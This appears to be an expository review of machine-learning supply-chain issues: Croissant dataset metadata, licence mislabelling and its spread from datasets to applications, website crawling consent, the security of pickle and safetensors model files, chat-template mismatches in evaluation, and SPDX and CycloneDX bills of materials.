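An extension for responsible AI adds fields about how people collected and labeled the data, its limitations, and any personal information in it. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, print a record for the demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients. A shortened version looks like this:

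| Part of the record | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata | Name and version | MIMIC-IV Demo Dataset, 2.2 |
| Dataset metadata | License | PhysioNet Restricted Health Data License 1.5.0 |
| Resources | File | Table of hospital admissions, with its hash |
| Structure | Patient number | 64-bit integer |
| Responsible AI | Intended uses | Clinical research and model development |
| Responsible AI | Limitations | Demo subset, not for clinical decisions |
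| Responsible AI | Personal information | De-identified under US health-privacy rules |

Croissant Baker, a program by Al Attrach and colleagues, detects the files and data types automatically, and a person supplies the rest of the dataset description. The license in this example is probably wrong, because they describe the same demo elsewhere as open-access.

### How complete and correct the records are

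By 2024, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML together described more than 400,000 datasets in the Croissant format, and Google Dataset Search let users filter for them. According to Akhtar and colleagues, adopting Croissant took little effort because it extends Schema.org and the sites did not have to change how they stored data. An ONNX converter, by contrast, has to reproduce a model's calculations.

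Dataset-hosting sites can automatically generate the file list and data types in a Croissant metadata file, but someone has to write down the dataset's limitations and origin. The number of datasets with Croissant files is therefore weak evidence of how many carry useful warnings. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires responsible-AI metadata with every dataset submission, as Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) report in *CroissantMiner*. After the 2025 conference, 16% of authors in the datasets track reported difficulty submitting, mainly because of hosting limits and trouble generating Croissant files.

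The automatic records can also be incomplete or wrong. When Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle, Hugging Face produced no field descriptions for five, and Kaggle produced none for three. For one of the others, Hugging Face merged five separate tables into a single training split. Kaggle labeled four columns in a hospital dataset as dates, although they contained the number of minutes since a patient's admission. A program that used the label might reject a value of 1,440 or convert it into a meaningless date.

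This comparison probably understates how well the sites handle ordinary data. Al Attrach and colleagues have a competing tool, and most of their seven datasets are medical, some in specialized formats. They also ran Croissant Baker on 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025 and compared its data types with those in the submitted records. The two agreed on 97.9% of 235 fields. This suggests that common data types cause few problems, though both could be wrong where they agree. On 55 genomics datasets, all 21 disagreements arose because the human-written records labeled whole-number columns as decimals.

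The descriptions people have to write are less complete. Arda and colleagues looked for 30 Croissant fields in 602 papers that introduced datasets, most of them chosen for their popularity on Hugging Face. The average paper documented 19.2 fields, or 64%. More than 90% of the papers described intended uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of data collection or explained what data was missing.

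Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the fields, and people checked its work for only 102 of the papers. In those 102, 36% of the responsible-AI fields were empty, compared with 12% of the core fields. The study covers only what the papers contain, so some of the missing information could be on the datasets' web pages.

Even a completed field can be ambiguous. Annotators in the same study agreed about the "publisher" field less often than expected by chance, because some took it to mean the site hosting the data, some the conference, and others the authors' institution. In an earlier user study by Akhtar and colleagues, nine volunteers often confused "publisher" with "creator". All nine came from the Croissant community, so other users would probably have more trouble. A program that searched for every dataset from one publisher would miss some and include others by mistake, even though every record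 followed the schema.

### Licenses after a dataset is merged

Developers often build a collection for fine-tuning by combining hundreds of existing datasets. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 datasets in 44 such collections. For each one, they searched the paper, the code repository and the hosting pages for a license that the creators had given to the data itself. They then compared it with the label on each site. These are the results for Hugging Face, grouped here into three categories:

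| Creators' license | Datasets | Site: commercial use allowed | Site: no license given | Site: non-commercial or academic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| Non-commercial or academic only | 432 | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| None found | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |

Mahari and colleagues report that 66% of Hugging Face's license labels were in the wrong category, though about three-quarters of these errors were missing labels rather than false ones (calculated from their table). When the site gave a license, it was in the wrong category about 54% of the time. The most harmful errors affected 122 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use when their creators' terms did not allow it. Contributors often seem to have copied the license of the accompanying code, which can differ from that of the data.

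The number of restricted datasets also depends on the disputed choice to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial license. The terms forbid using the company's models' output to develop competing models. Mahari and colleagues counted them this way, but acknowledge that they may not bind people who obtained the output from someone else.

Share-alike clauses also create a problem for merging datasets. They require anyone who adapts the data to release the result under the same license, and about 30% of the datasets had one. If dataset A requires license A and dataset B requires license B, no single license for the merged collection satisfies both. Mahari and colleagues found that people frequently replaced such terms with stricter or looser ones. They propose keeping a machine-readable list with an entry for every source, so two collections can be merged by joining their lists. This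 preserves each creator's terms but doesn't resolve conflicts between those terms.

### What reaches the finished application

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licenses from datasets to models to applications. One of their examples is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 applications on GitHub use. The model is labeled Apache-2.0, a license that permits almost any use. But of the 21 datasets its developers list as training data, nine have no declared license and three have share-alike terms.

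The study covers 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared license. In the other 87,639 chains, permissive licenses such as Apache-2.0 persisted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Share-alike licenses persisted in 739 of 15,678 cases, or 4.7%.

StarCoder, a model that writes code, is the most relevant case for safety. It has one of the licenses written for machine learning, which prohibit uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a license, 314 declared a different kind. Jewitt and colleagues tracked only license labels, not warnings such as "not for clinical decisions". Warnings are probably dropped at least as often, since a license at least has some legal force.

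Jewitt and colleagues call these changes "license laundering", but labels alone cannot prove all that the term suggests. The law is unclear on whether a model must carry the license of its training data. A developer who publishes an application under Apache-2.0 may be licensing only their own code, not the model the application downloads. Because the study counts chains, a few popular datasets also strongly affect the percentages. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labeled images with no declared license, reaches 1,709 applications by itself.

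The top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of cases in which a licensed model was trained on unlicensed data. Clarifying the terms of those datasets would therefore help far more than asking every developer to check licenses.

Most models can't be traced this way because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Another audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), started with 1,922,385 models and could place only 6,664 in a complete chain. We don't know whether developers who disclose their data handle licenses better than those who don't.

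### Consent that changes after the copy

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. They can also set conditions in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined both for 14,000 web domains in three large training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

In mid-2023, sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler supplied about 1% of the text in these collections. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and 20–33% among the largest sites. These figures overstate the restrictions on any one company, because blocking a single crawler was enough for a site to count. Among the largest sites in C4, those blocking OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text and those blocking Meta 4.1%. Some owners may object more to OpenAI, but robots.txt also requires owners to name each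 crawler they want to treat differently, and many may not have known about Meta's crawler.

A website's terms of service and its robots.txt file often contradict each other. Terms of service restricted crawling for about 45% of the text in C4, far more than robots.txt did. Most crawlers check only robots.txt, so they miss restrictions that appear only in the terms.

A copied dataset can't reflect objections that websites raise later. C4 comes from pages collected in April 2019, before most of these restrictions existed, and a developer who downloads it today isn't told if a site has since objected. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the earlier lack of restrictions as consent.

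Croissant 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, can record a dataset's history and conditions of use in a form that software can check. A loading program could then refuse data whose conditions rule out training, but only if it checks them and whoever copies the data also copies the record. The conditions would also need updating when a website changes its terms.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

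Model files can harm the people who open them. Python's pickle module, which PyTorch has long used to save models, can store almost any object as instructions for rebuilding it, and Python carries out those instructions when someone loads the file. Many harmless models need instructions that call functions, but an attacker can use such instructions to run code on the computer of anyone who loads the file, for example to steal passwords.

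Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each block of numbers by name, with its number type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the numbers. A block with two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers takes up 12 bytes, so its entry might give positions 0 to 12. The loading program copies those bytes into memory and has no instructions from the file to run. It can also check that the block's shape matches its length.

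Safetensors protects only the file that stores a model's weights. Some models also come with Python code for an unusual architecture, and users who run that code still have to trust its author.

A GGUF file, the format llama.cpp uses, contains the model's parameters, often in compressed form, along with a description of the architecture, the tokenizer's vocabulary and usually the chat template. Having all of this in one file is convenient for someone running a model on a laptop. But if the developer later corrects the template, existing GGUF copies keep the old one until somebody rebuilds them or supplies the correction separately.

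Sources disagree about how dangerous some of the other formats are. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX among the formats that can carry injected code. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that attackers could abuse ONNX in specific settings but that nobody has observed a real attack. It also reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle.

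### Why pickle files persist

Kellas and colleagues measured which model file formats people use on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years. Their last measurement, in March 2025, covered 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 44.9% contained a pickle file, two and a half years after the release of safetensors. They report that 21% had only pickle files, but elsewhere they count 4,553 such repositories, which would be 27% of the sample. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

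Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was rising. That total is too high as a measure of the danger, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many users probably loaded the safer file. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month.

Developers often keep the old file after converting a model so that older programs still work. Others stay with pickle out of habit or because conversion causes problems. The new format can therefore remove the danger for everyone who uses it while many dangerous files remain available.

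It is harder to say how many files are actually malicious. Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found that the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold from one year to the next, but without the starting rate, we can infer little about the risk to an ordinary user.

PyTorch now offers some protection for people who still need pickle. By default, recent versions allow a file to call only a short list of approved functions. When Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch would refuse to load under this default. Visible failures like this usually do the least harm, but the obvious way to remove this error is to switch off the protection. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, did so to load their own harmless models.

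PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues propose, instead examines a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. In a test with 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, it blocked all the malicious ones and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. It would still reject about one harmless model in five, so some users would be tempted to turn off this protection too.

### How a wrong chat template goes unnoticed

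Chat templates cause trouble of the opposite kind, because the wrong one produces no error at all. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a standard prompt with a single message as

*x* = *b* ⊕ *r*₁ ⊕ *m* ⊕ *e* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *r*₂,

where ⊕ means "followed by". Here *b* and *e* are markers for the beginning and end of a turn, *r*₁ is the user's role, *m* is the message, and *r*₂ is the model's role. The prompt ends with *r*₂ so that the model's answer comes next.

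A model is fine-tuned on thousands of conversations in this layout, and each marker is usually a single token in its vocabulary. If a program uses another model's markers, the tokenizer may split them into ordinary word fragments, so the model receives a few odd characters around the question instead of the usual start of a turn. The model still answers, because any string of text is valid input, but the layout rarely or never appeared in its training.

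The inference engine and the model must also use the same end marker, because the engine stops generating when the model produces that marker. If their markers differ, the model may finish its answer, then write the user's next question and reply to that too. A harness that reads the last number in the output as the answer would then grade the wrong number.

Even a small mistake can substantially lower a model's scores. Ollama's extra start marker lowered two models' scores on school mathematics by 7 or 8 points. The effects of safety training can also depend on the expected format, so a refusal rate measured with one template may not hold for another. An evaluator can catch most template errors by saving the exact tokens the engine receives for a few prompts and comparing them with the output of the developer's own template.

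### SPDX and CycloneDX

A company that uses an AI system may want one list of everything in it, including the model files, datasets and libraries. Software companies already use such lists, known as bills of materials, to check licenses and find components with security flaws. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, began as a way to record open-source licenses, and version 3.0 added sections for AI models and datasets. CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, can list models and data alongside code.

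Both formats can record a component's supplier, version, hash and license, but they arrange the information differently. A supplier whose customers want different formats has to produce both or convert one into the other.

The choice of format matters less than whether developers supply the information. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, either format could list the model and its 21 datasets, with nine licenses left blank. Jewitt and colleagues point out that tools for ordinary software trace components through the files that package managers use. If such a file omits a required library, the program may fail to run and somebody will add it, but a model runs equally well without a list of its training data.
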